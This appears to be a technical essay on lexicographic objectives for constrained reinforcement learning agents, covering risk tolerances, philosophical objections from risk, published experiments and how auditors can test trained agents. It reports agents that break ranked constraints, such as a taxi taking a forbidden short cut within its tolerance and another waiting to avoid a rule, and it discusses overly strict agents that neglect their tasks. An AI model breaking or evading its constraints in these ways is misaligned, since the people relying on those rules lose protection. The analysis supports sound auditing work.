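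Skalse and colleagues rely on a gap of this kind in their main theorem, which says that their Q-learning agent converges to the strict order. Among other conditions, the per-step tolerance η must satisfy

0 < η < min |Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, a′)|,

where the minimum runs over all objectives i, all states s and all pairs of different actions a and a′.

Taken literally, this condition excludes every case in which a secondary objective is useful. If two actions tie on the primary objective, the minimum is zero and no tolerance satisfies the condition. If no two actions tie, the primary objective alone determines every choice. Suppose we add a fourth action, d, to Alcaraz's table, with no violations and a reward of 12. A strict learner should pick d because it ties with a on violations and earns more, but the theorem as stated does not cover this case.

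The proof does seem to cover it. Skalse and colleagues use the condition to show that, from some point in training onwards, the filter keeps exactly the actions that a perfect strict comparison would keep. The estimated violations for a and d converge to the same number, so their difference eventually falls below any positive tolerance and the filter keeps both actions. The estimates for a and c converge to numbers 0.2 apart, so the filter eventually removes c if η is below 0.2. The proof therefore requires only that η be smaller than the smallest *non-zero* difference. A designer still cannot check this in advance, because she does not know the Q-values before training.

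### Randomising and continuous choices

An agent that has an overall tolerance and may randomise uses all of it, even when δ is small. For δ up to 0.2, the best policy for Alcaraz's three actions picks c with probability 5δ and a otherwise, which earns 10 + 25δ. With δ = 0.01 the agent picks c 5% of the time and earns 10.25, and with δ = 0.0001 it picks c 0.05% of the time and earns 10.0025. As δ shrinks, the policy approaches the absolutist's smoothly but reaches it only at zero. With a tolerance of one in a million, Leona still kills her healthy patient one time in a million, and an absolutist would condemn her for it.

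A weighted sum, V2 + λV1, can reproduce the strict choice exactly in a finite problem. Let v(0) be the highest V2 among the policies that attain V1*. A policy π with a lower V1 loses to the best of these whenever λ is greater than

(V2(π) − v(0)) / (V1* − V1(π)),

the extra good that π does per unit of V1 it gives up. There are finitely many policies that never randomise, and mixing them cannot produce a higher ratio than the highest one among them. The ratio is 25 for c and 10 for b, so an agent with any λ above 25 always picks a.

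In a known and unchanging world, then, a designer can build an absolutist with a large enough penalty. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* similarly concedes that a single reward may suffice for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed. But how large the penalty must be depends on the world. If c's reward rises from 15 to 20, its ratio rises to 50, and an agent with λ = 30 switches to c. The penalty λ has to exceed five million to stop Janik from killing. With any finite λ, the agent will kill if enough lives are at stake.

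When choices vary continuously, no λ may be large enough even for a single problem. Suppose a robot can exceed its safest speed by any amount x, with V1 = −x² and V2 = x. The first small increase in speed adds almost no risk. A tolerance of δ allows any x up to √δ, so the best V2 is √δ. The slope of √δ with respect to δ gives the exchange rate, λ = 1/(2√δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks to zero.

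| Tolerance δ | Best extra speed x | Exchange rate λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 500 |

As δ shrinks, the robot slows towards its safest speed and λ grows without limit. An agent that maximises x − λx² chooses x = 1/(2λ), so a large enough λ brings it arbitrarily close to the safest speed, x = 0, but no finite λ makes it drive at exactly that speed.

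In some problems, shrinking δ does not bring the learner closer to absolutism unless δ reaches exactly zero. Suppose an engineer can save 1,000 people from a fire by flooding a tunnel, but someone may still be inside. She can check the tunnel as often as she likes, and each check halves the chance that flooding it will kill someone but never brings that chance to zero. Real checks take time, but if they took none, any positive tolerance would let her flood the tunnel after enough of them. With δ = 0.001, ten checks are enough. At δ = 0 she can never flood it, and the 1,000 people die.

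### The tolerance that a learner needs anyway

Someone who wants to model absolutism still cannot just set the tolerance to zero during training, because the learner works with estimates. Estimates from a neural network almost never tie exactly, and neither do estimates of risks that the agent cannot avoid. Exact ties do occur if a learner keeps its Q-values in a table, starts them all at zero and never sees an infringement after either of two actions, because both estimates then stay at zero.

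Suppose two roads each carry a 1% chance of a minor infringement, and the agent has driven each of them 10,000 times. Chance alone will typically make its two estimates of that risk differ by about 0.001. With no tolerance, the agent takes the road with the lower estimated risk, however much more good it could do by taking the other. With a tolerance of 0.003, it would usually keep both roads as options.

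This numerical tolerance allows for errors in the estimates, not for an acceptable amount of wrongdoing, so it should shrink as the estimates improve. Skalse and colleagues warn that it must not shrink too fast. If it falls below the remaining error, the agent may wrongly discard one of two tied actions while learning the secondary objective, and may keep doing so. If the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, a tolerance proportional to 1/n will eventually be too small, while one proportional to the fourth root of 1/n will stay large enough. Their theorem requires the tolerance to settle at a positive value, but they expect that letting it fall to zero very slowly will work in practice.

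Even with perfect estimates, the Lagrangian method would need a positive tolerance to satisfy Slater's condition. At zero tolerance, for example, no finite λ holds the speeding robot at the safest speed. The tolerance in this method has to shrink *faster* than the slowest learning rate, so a designer should not copy a schedule from one of the paper's methods to the other.

A numerical tolerance can still have moral effects. A learner that ignores differences of 0.003 to allow for noise also ignores a real three-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, which is as much risk as three million trips to the supermarket. More training helps only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that the risk of a trip is below one in a billion, the agent would need about three billion trips without a death. For a learner to act on such small differences, someone has to give it the probabilities, because it will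 not discover them by trial and error.

Unlike an absolutist, a moderate designer can allow for estimation errors by making her filter stricter than her moral tolerance. Suppose her tolerance is 0.01 and each estimated shortfall is within 0.002 of the truth. If she sets the filter at 0.008, every action that passes has a true shortfall of at most 0.01. Every action that truly ties with the best also passes, because its estimated shortfall is at most 0.002. An absolutist's filter discards actions that truly tie if it is set at zero, and may admit a slightly riskier action if it is set above zero. The absolutist should at least record how much of the tolerance is there to allow for numerical error, so that nobody later mistakes it for a judgement about acceptable wrongdoing.

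### Any risk outweighs any good

Suppose that the designer somehow overcomes these problems and builds a perfect strict learner. The axiom that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives for infinitely bad outcomes, called Safety First, describes its attitude to risk. Take an infinitely bad outcome, such as a killing, and any two gambles p and q that cannot lead to it. For every probability ε > 0, however small, the axiom says that

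a gamble with probability ε of the killing and probability 1 − ε of p is worse than q.

This holds even if p would save a million people and q would save nobody.

The version for sequences of events is harsher. Each reward counts only in proportion to the probability that no violation follows it, and a violation ends the sequence. If the surgeon kills her patient to save a million people, her result gets the same value as if she had killed him for nothing. An absolutist can consistently think that both killings were wrong but the first had a better outcome. The learner's separate V1 and V2 preserve this difference because they include the lives saved whether or not the agent has killed anyone.

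A strict order still handles risk better than an infinite penalty does. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medications would cure the disease, but their probabilities of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If the patient's death has infinite disvalue, all three have an expected value of minus infinity, so expected value doesn't favour the safest. Under a lexicographic order, their primary values are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, and the doctor correctly chooses the third medication.

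### The objection from risk

The trouble begins when the safest option is not the one that does the most good. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used cases of this kind to attack absolutism. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the attack to any theory on which some reasons always defeat others. He asks what an agent should do when an act would do a great deal of good but has some probability p of breaking an absolute constraint, and considers three answers:

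- *Zero risk tolerance*: the act is wrong whenever p is above zero. Almost any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make almost everything wrong.
- *Maximal risk tolerance*: enough good can justify the act whenever p is below 1. Almost nothing is completely certain, so the constraint would almost never apply.
- *A risk threshold*: the act is wrong whatever its benefits if p is above some level t, but enough good can justify it if p is below t.

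Jackson and Smith found a problem with the threshold, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. As Tarsney presents their case, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. She may kill a deliberate attacker but not an innocent person who endangers others by accident, and she is unsure which kind each skier is. Suppose that t is 5% and that each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible on its own. But if she shoots both skiers, the chance that she kills at least one innocent person is nearly 8%, so it seems that she may not shoot both.

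Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if it is all right to do A whether or not you do B, and all right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is all right to do both. If a bomb has two wires and it is safe to cut either one but not both, the principle doesn't apply, because cutting one wire makes it dangerous to cut the other. The skiers are different, because shooting one does not make the other any more likely to be innocent.

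### How absolutists reply

One reply is to limit the constraint to intended harm, on the grounds that people usually know what they intend. Huemer answers that this does not help when the agent intends to harm someone who might be innocent. The bystander knows that she intends to shoot the skier, but she does not know whether she is permitted to shoot him.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends a threshold by basing constraints on the status of individual people. On this view, risks to different people do not add up to a risk that anyone could complain of. Each skier faces only a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, so the bystander may shoot both.

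Huemer's answer to this kind of view is a soldier with three ways to end a war, each of which would save many times more people than it killed. If t is 10%, the limit on individual risk rules out only the first:

| Tactic | Greatest risk to any one innocent person | Innocent people killed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are all innocent (10% chance) or all combatants | 10% | 50 |
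| Destroy one of ten cities, picked at random, each with a million innocent residents | 10% | 1,000,000 |

A learner whose V1 counts expected killings makes the right choice here and shoots the man. A designer would therefore be unwise to adopt greatest individual risk as the primary objective, even though doing so removes the inconsistency about the skiers.

On Tarsney's view that deontologists judge each choice separately, the bystander may shoot both skiers because she may shoot each of them. This remains true if she can also hit both with one bullet, because she is still making two choices. But if her only options are to shoot both with one bullet or to shoot neither, she may not shoot, because she is making one choice with a risk of nearly 8%. It seems strange that she may fire that one bullet only if she could also have shot the skiers separately, and Tarsney admits that this is a real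 drawback.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach distinguishes two kinds of absolutism that critics often treat as one. In the first, whether an act is forbidden depends only on the act itself. He proves that such a theory cannot simultaneously permit some risks, forbid others, give a verdict on every act, and treat morally equivalent acts alike, because permissible risks can add up to a forbidden one. In the second, an act can be forbidden because the agent had a less wrongful alternative. He argues that some forms of absolutism can give adequate guidance about risk.

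A fixed floor is vulnerable to Lee-Stronach's proof, because it forbids any policy below a set level of V1, whatever the alternatives are. The strict learner is an absolutist of the second kind. It always has a permissible option, so the objection that zero risk tolerance makes everything wrong does not apply to it. But it is still absurdly demanding, because it could spend all its time minimising the chance of breaking a forgotten promise.

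Benavoli and colleagues designed an agent to put shutdown instructions first. It would face the same difficulty if its ordinary actions carried small and unequal risks of interfering with a shutdown. It would always choose the lowest-risk action, even if that meant doing its task badly.

### Whether a small tolerance helps

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) notes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance about risk if agents ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. A small tolerance works in much the same way. In practice it is a large improvement over zero tolerance, because the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable risk affects almost everything people do at δ = 0 but relatively few acts at δ = one in a million.

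The problem of combining risks remains, but its form depends on the kind of tolerance. A per-step tolerance sets a risk threshold for each choice. With η = 0.05, the learner shoots both skiers if it decides about them one after the other, but not if it can stop them only with a single shot. Its behaviour also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If a one-second manoeuvre carries an 8% risk of killing someone, a robot that makes one decision a second rejects it. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, each might add only 0.8%, and the robot accepts them all.

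An overall tolerance avoids this inconsistency because it limits the total risk, but it makes what an agent may do now depend on unrelated risks. With δ = 0.05, the learner shoots one skier for certain and the other with probability 0.25. If it cannot randomise, it saves one group of ten people and lets another ten die, although saving either group carries the same risk. If each trip to the supermarket carries a one-in-a-billion risk, a lifetime tolerance of one in a million runs out after 1,000 trips, or about 20 years of weekly shopping.

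Huemer raises a similar objection about criminal trials. Suppose a court convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is below 0.005%. A million convictions just below that limit would include about 50 innocent people, even though the limit seems more than cautious enough. A total limit of 0.05 expected wrongful convictions would stop the court after 1,000 convictions at that risk. If each juror has a separate limit instead, someone who has already helped convict a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence needs stronger evidence next time than a new juror does. Copies of an agent that share one tolerance face the same problem, since each must be more cautious whenever the designer adds another.

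Tarsney shows how hard it is for an absolutist to permit any risk of killing an innocent person without also permitting knowing killing. Suppose an agent may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. Then a thousand agents may each do so, which makes it almost certain that someone innocent dies. If they may, presumably one agent may take the same thousand risks over her lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing a single button. It should make no difference if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people are sure to die, or if she knows their names. She would then be knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000.

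An overall tolerance blocks this argument at the step from many agents to one, because the single agent runs out of tolerance. A per-step tolerance blocks it at the later step from a thousand choices to one. Tarsney thinks this later step is the least implausible one for an absolutist to resist, which gives the per-step form a small advantage. In both cases, though, the learner refuses because of how the risks are grouped, and it is hard to see why that should matter to the people who might die.

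On Huemer's threshold view, a risk below t still needs enough good to justify it, whereas a learner with a tolerance accepts a risk within it for any gain. With a tolerance of 0.01, Martin Smith's doctor could give the second medication instead of the third just because it was slightly cheaper, since the second medication's extra risk of death is a little under 0.01. Smith calls risks small enough to ignore *de minimis* and warns that introducing them could destabilise decision theory. He proposes to define them by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. This would probably rule out killing by lot, because there is nothing abnormal about any particular number coming up. But a learner would need a measure of abnormality, which its estimates of V1 do not provide.

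Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weights. If a violation that is certain to occur has a finite weight W, then a violation with probability p has a weight of p × W, and the act is permissible only if the good at stake exceeds that. This is the weighted sum again, with W as λ. It explains, without a separate tolerance, why a one-in-a-billion risk is acceptable for an ordinary errand and a 20% risk is not.

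Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, raises a problem for very large weights. Suppose a constraint forbids a certain kind of act even to save a million lives, so W is more than a million lives. An agent can save 10,000 people by doing something that is probably harmless, but a few morally sensitive people believe the constraint forbids it, and she gives them a 1% chance of being right. One per cent of W is more than 10,000 lives, so she has to let the 10,000 die. Pruss finds this very implausible. The problem is much smaller for a moderate who sets W at 1,000 lives, because a 1% chance of a violation then weighs only as much as ten lives. A strict learner would let the 10,000 die even if the chance were one in a billion. A learner with a tolerance of 0.02 would save them, but it would also take the same 1% chance of doing something forbidden to save itself a minute.

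## Training the agent and auditing its conduct

A trained agent can break its constraint because its tolerance allows it or because it never learned to do better. Its behavior can look the same in either case. In published experiments, poor learning seems to have caused far more infringements than tolerance has.

### Earlier results: carts, grids and mazes

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues trained three lexicographic learners ten times each on three safety tasks. In every task the primary objective was to keep a safety cost low. One learner filtered actions by their Q-values, and its tolerance was a small percentage of the best Q-value. The other two used the Lagrangian method, with a tolerance that shrank during training.

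In the pole-balancing task, the agent earned more reward the higher it held the pole and paid a cost if its cart left a safe region. The Lagrangian learners stayed inside the region but earned little. The filtering learner earned about as much as ordinary learners with no safety objective, but it sometimes strayed outside. The task allows policies that earn a high reward without ever leaving the region, and the learner's slack tolerance was only 0.1%, so poor learning is a more likely cause of the straying than the tolerance.

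In the grid task, the agent had to reach a goal quickly without entering unsafe squares, and one step in ten took it in a random direction. The filtering learner was the safest but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the start. This may be the supermarket problem in a trained agent, since a 5% tolerance allows almost nothing when the best attainable score is close to zero. The learner may instead have failed to find the goal. The Lagrangian learners took slightly more risk and earned the most reward.

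The priority failed completely at the busy intersection, where every learner collided about as often as a random driver. The filtering learner's 5% tolerance cannot explain this, since agents without a tolerance did no better.

Skalse and colleagues note that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning. An agent may commit many infringements before it settles on a policy that commits few, so a designer should train it in simulation if the infringements would harm anyone. Learning time rose less than proportionally with the number of objectives, which helps a designer who wants to rank several norms separately.

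*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested its projection method on two mazes, using a fixed floor instead of a tolerance. In the first maze, the primary objective was to avoid bad tiles and the secondary objective was to finish quickly. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes. In the second, the primary objective was to reach the goal and the secondary objective was to avoid bad tiles. Only four of ten runs met the same standard after 4,000 training episodes. These results improve on the older clipped Q-learning, which cannot solve either kind of problem, but a 90% success rate would be far too low for an agent whose primary objective was to avoid killing people.

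In a third test, the agent had to find a particular fruit at the end of a branching path, with six nutrients as ranked objectives. Using the projection method, it found the fruit only with a suitable safety angle Δ. It failed with Δ at zero, which supports the paper's argument that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not enough to protect the higher objective.

### Strict agents that break the order

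Qiu and colleagues set every tolerance to zero in their 2025 experiments, so any avoidable infringement by their own learner must come from training. In their simplest task, an agent had to stay on a map, keep out of a rectangular obstacle, and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. The table gives average scores over ten training runs of a million steps each. The best possible scores for the first two objectives are 100 and 0.

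| Learner | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection with a fixed floor | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Lagrangian method | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| Qiu's method without random focus on higher priorities | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| Qiu's full method | 98 | 0 | 427 |

The first three learners generally went through the obstacle and scored more on the goal as a result. They had learned early in training to head for the goal and never discovered the narrow way around. Qiu's full method overcame the same problem by regularly training on the higher priorities by themselves. Someone who saw only the first three learners' scores might wrongly conclude that the designer had given them a generous tolerance.

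A strict order would still rank the full method last, because 98 is less than 100 on the most important objective. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to leftover random exploration, which is plausible. But a reader can call their method the best only by treating 98 and 100 as a tie, which means applying a tolerance when judging the results.

With two goals, the agent trained with the full method scored higher on whichever goal had priority. It scored 587 on the green goal and 459 on the red one when green had priority, and 591 on red and 426 on green when red did. Without the random focus on higher priorities, the agent scored about 600 on the lower-ranked goal and only 199 or 258 on the higher-ranked one.

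A harder test used a simulated humanoid whose priorities were, in order, staying upright, moving forward and saving energy. Over five runs, Qiu's method scored 543 for staying upright, against 571 for an ordinary learner that maximised a weighted sum, and 108 for moving forward, against 62. The scores for staying upright varied enough between runs that the gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, Qiu's method gave up some of its first priority for its second despite having zero tolerance, and protected the first less well than the learner that explicitly traded the two.

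### A taxi that uses its tolerance

Alcaraz provides the clearest case of an agent infringing because its tolerance allowed it. Both taxis in the pavement test learned from the same signals and differed only in how they selected actions, so the tolerance of 1 very probably made one of them take the forbidden short cut.

The benefit was small by a moderate's standards. The taxi loses one point per step, or half a point if it drives fast, so the violation made the trip only slightly quicker. Alcaraz does not report how many points the short cut saved. He judged the finished agents by watching a separate run instead of measuring how often they committed violations.

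In an easier version of the task, the agents learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. They lost the other two because their clock counted time in blocks of five steps, so they could not tell exactly when their exemption from the parking rule was about to begin. In another version, the speed limit sometimes applied even when the taxi would normally have been exempt, and the agents learned to obey it.

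The agents improved unevenly during training. In one version, average reward fell at first as violations became rarer, because the taxi stopped picking up passengers on the road before it learned to pick them up from a legal parking spot. An auditor testing it at that stage might have mistaken incomplete learning for excessive strictness.

### Ranking harmlessness above helpfulness

Designers can also train language models in lexicographic order. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, rank harmlessness above helpfulness for questions where a bad answer could do serious damage, such as a request for advice from someone thinking about self-harm. In some of their experiments honesty takes the place of harmlessness. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, in four steps:

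1. The model writes several answers to a question and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. It then writes a refined answer that tries to improve on both.
2. Two filters discard unreliable material. One drops the question unless the refined answer beats all the others on both scores. The other drops it if the scores vary too much or not at all.
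3. The method pairs up the remaining answers. The more harmless answer wins, and the more helpful one wins if they tie on harmlessness.
4. Training makes the winning answers more likely, with more weight on pairs whose combined scores differ more.

The method has no tolerance, since its δ setting is the minimum difference between two answers that makes them worth comparing. But the whole-number scale has an effect similar to a tolerance, because two answers that differ slightly in harmlessness can receive the same score, much as with Barrington's rounding.

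The weights in the last step partly undermine the priority of harmlessness over helpfulness. Suppose one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, while another scores 7 for both. The lexicographic order ranks the first higher. But both answers total 14, so the comparison has a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from it. Training therefore neglects some of the cases in which the model would have to sacrifice helpfulness for harmlessness.

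On 500 test questions from the SafeRLHF safety dataset, the Llama model's average harmlessness rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14, as judged by GPT-4o. Harmlessness did not fall, so the priority held in that sense. But a variant of the method with a different training formula scored 9.96 and 5.80, and a strict priority on harmlessness would rank that variant higher. In a weighted sum of the two scores, the main method ranks higher only if harmlessness counts for less than about 22 times as much as helpfulness.

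The two judges rank the models differently on harmlessness in a second dataset, WildGuard. GPT-4o scored a model trained only to imitate the winning answers as more harmless than the model trained with the full method (9.79 to 8.85), though much less helpful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the full method higher on harmlessness (8.22 to 7.46). These conflicting scores make it hard to tell which model followed the priority better.

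The result for the Llama model trained on SafeRLHF and tested on WildGuard is more telling. Its harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 while its helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. If the two objectives conflicted on these unfamiliar questions, a lexicographic learner should change in this way.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum reproduces their order if harmlessness has a large enough weight. Helpfulness scores from 1 to 10 differ by at most nine points, so with whole-number scores any weight above nine is enough. Their strict order therefore ranks any two answers the same way as a weighted sum with a weight of ten on harmlessness.

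### What an audit should find

An auditor needs a frozen copy of the finished agent and a simulator in which she can change its situation. Access to the training code makes the audit much stronger. The table gives the expected result of each check for an agent that has learned well. T is the moderate's threshold and λ is the weighing agent's exchange rate, both measured in lives.

| Check | Absolutist | Moderate | Weighing agent | Learner with a fixed tolerance |
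|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a trivial gain for a small but real risk of killing | Refuses | Refuses, unless the risk is negligible | Refuses if the gain is below λ times the risk | Accepts if the risk is within the tolerance |
| Raise the benefit of one certain killing | Always refuses | Switches at T | Switches at λ | Does not switch |
| Raise the benefit of a 10% risk of killing | Always refuses | Switches at T, or sooner on a sliding scale | Switches at a tenth of λ | Does not switch |
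| Add a terrible and useless option | No change | No change | No change | May change if the tolerance is a percentage |
| Remove an option the agent had rejected | No change | May change | No change | May change |
| Repeat the same case many times | Never infringes | Never infringes below T | Same choice every time, except at an exact tie | May infringe in a fixed share of runs |

To tell whether an infringement comes from poor learning or from the agent's tolerance, the auditor should first turn off any random exploration. Skalse and colleagues' filtering learner took 5% of its actions at random, and Alcaraz's taxis took at least 10% at random during training. An agent that keeps exploring after deployment will commit infringements that neither its tolerance nor its estimates explain.

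She should also count infringements herself instead of relying on the training score. Qiu's obstacle penalty, for example, depends on the distance to the nearest corner of the obstacle, so a path that clips a corner incurs almost no penalty, and the score could still round to zero. The score also wouldn't reveal norm avoidance, like that of the taxi that waited for evening.

She can then split the remaining shortfall in two. Let V1(δ) be the value of the agent as it stands, and V1(0) the value of an agent trained in the same way with zero tolerance. Then

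V1* − V1(δ) = [V1* − V1(0)] + [V1(0) − V1(δ)].

The first bracket measures poor learning, and the second estimates the effect of the tolerance. If the best attainable score is 0, the strict agent scores −0.2 and the tolerant agent scores −0.5, then poor learning accounts for 0.2 infringements and the tolerance for 0.3. Training results vary, so she should average each value over several runs. If she does not know V1*, she can use the score of the best policy available, even a cautious one written by hand, to get a minimum figure for poor learning.

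The zero-tolerance comparison is worth making because an infringement that brings a benefit can still result from poor learning. The reduced version of Qiu's method had no tolerance, yet its infringements came with almost 300 extra points on the goal. An infringement that brings no benefit usually indicates poor learning too, but a learner that breaks ties at random can also commit one within its tolerance. Once the auditor has set aside learning errors, an absolutist agent should have no avoidable infringements left. A moderate or weighing agent may have some, so the auditor has to examine what those infringements achieved.

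**Trivial gains.** For each remaining infringement, the auditor should estimate how much more good it did than the best course of action that avoided it. The smallest benefit matters more than the average, because one large benefit can hide many trivial ones. If an agent takes nine serious risks to save a minute each and a tenth to save 10,000 people, the average benefit is about 1,000 lives, but a moderate would not have taken the first nine risks. The auditor can also test the agent with trivial gains, such as a delivery route that is a few seconds faster but endangers a pedestrian.

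**Different stakes.** The auditor should next keep the infringement fixed and raise the benefit, for example from five lives to 50, 500, 5,000 and 5 million. If the infringement is one certain killing, a learner with a fixed tolerance can be identified because its choice never changes. A moderate with a threshold of 1,000 lives cannot be told from a weighing agent with λ = 1,000, because both switch at 1,000. Repeating the series with a 10% risk of killing separates them if the moderate's threshold is fixed, because the weighing agent now switches at 100 lives and the moderate still switches at 1,000. A moderate whose threshold is strictly proportional to the risk also switches at 100, and no test of choices alone can tell it from a weighing agent.

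She has to vary the benefit of the infringement. Raising the taxi's fare from 100 points to 1,000 would not change this benefit, because the taxi earns the fare whether or not it crosses the pavement. Raising the penalty for each step from one point to ten would make the short cut ten times as valuable without changing the violation. A short cut that saved four steps at the full penalty would then be worth 40 points instead of 4. A weighing agent that counted a violation as 20 points would refuse the short cut at 4 points and take it at 40. The taxi with a tolerance of 1 would take it in both cases.

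The auditor should not put all the cases in the same simulated world, because an agent with an overall tolerance may then infringe only when millions of lives are at stake and so look like a moderate. To detect this, she needs to retrain the agent separately for each level of benefit. If she can only test the finished agent, its failure to respond to higher stakes may just mean that it never encountered them in training.

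Removing options tests whether the agent measures its tolerance from the best option available. In the earlier example with a tolerance of 0.3, the learner preferred a 20% risk of killing to a 40% risk when it could also refrain altogether, but preferred the 40% risk when it could not refrain. An absolutist never prefers the 40% risk, and takes the 20% risk only when it cannot refrain.

This check is less conclusive for a moderate. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and the options are to kill nobody, kill one person to save 600, or kill two to save 1,200. A moderate who compares each option with killing nobody may choose to kill two. If killing nobody becomes impossible, the same moderate may kill only one, because the second killing saves only 600 more people. There is a moral explanation for this change. There is no such explanation if the agent changes its choice when a useless atrocity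 is added to the options, so that change counts clearly against it.

A single test can easily miss an agent that infringes at random. If the agent infringes with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no infringement in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one infringement, the auditor needs nine runs if p is 30% and 299 if p is 1%. The auditor should also vary details that ought not to matter, such as patients' record numbers, because an agent that never randomises can still use them to select the cases in which it infringes.

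Repeating a test on one agent is different from testing several agents trained in the same way. If ten training runs produce three agents that always kill and seven that never do, the average is the same as for ten agents that each kill 30% of the time. But the causes differ, and in the first case the designer can simply discard the three bad agents. Average scores often obscure this difference. In Qiu's task with two goals, the Lagrangian method averaged −10 for avoiding the obstacle, with a standard deviation of 8. The agent may have gone straight through the obstacle in some runs and avoided it in others, or it may have cut across part of it in most runs.

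Language models need the same care. Huang and colleagues generated the test answers at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. People often use such models at higher temperatures, where a harmful answer might appear once in a hundred attempts. Their averages could also hide rare failures. An average harmlessness score of 9.90 over 500 questions could include five answers with the worst possible score, 1, if nearly all the others scored 10.
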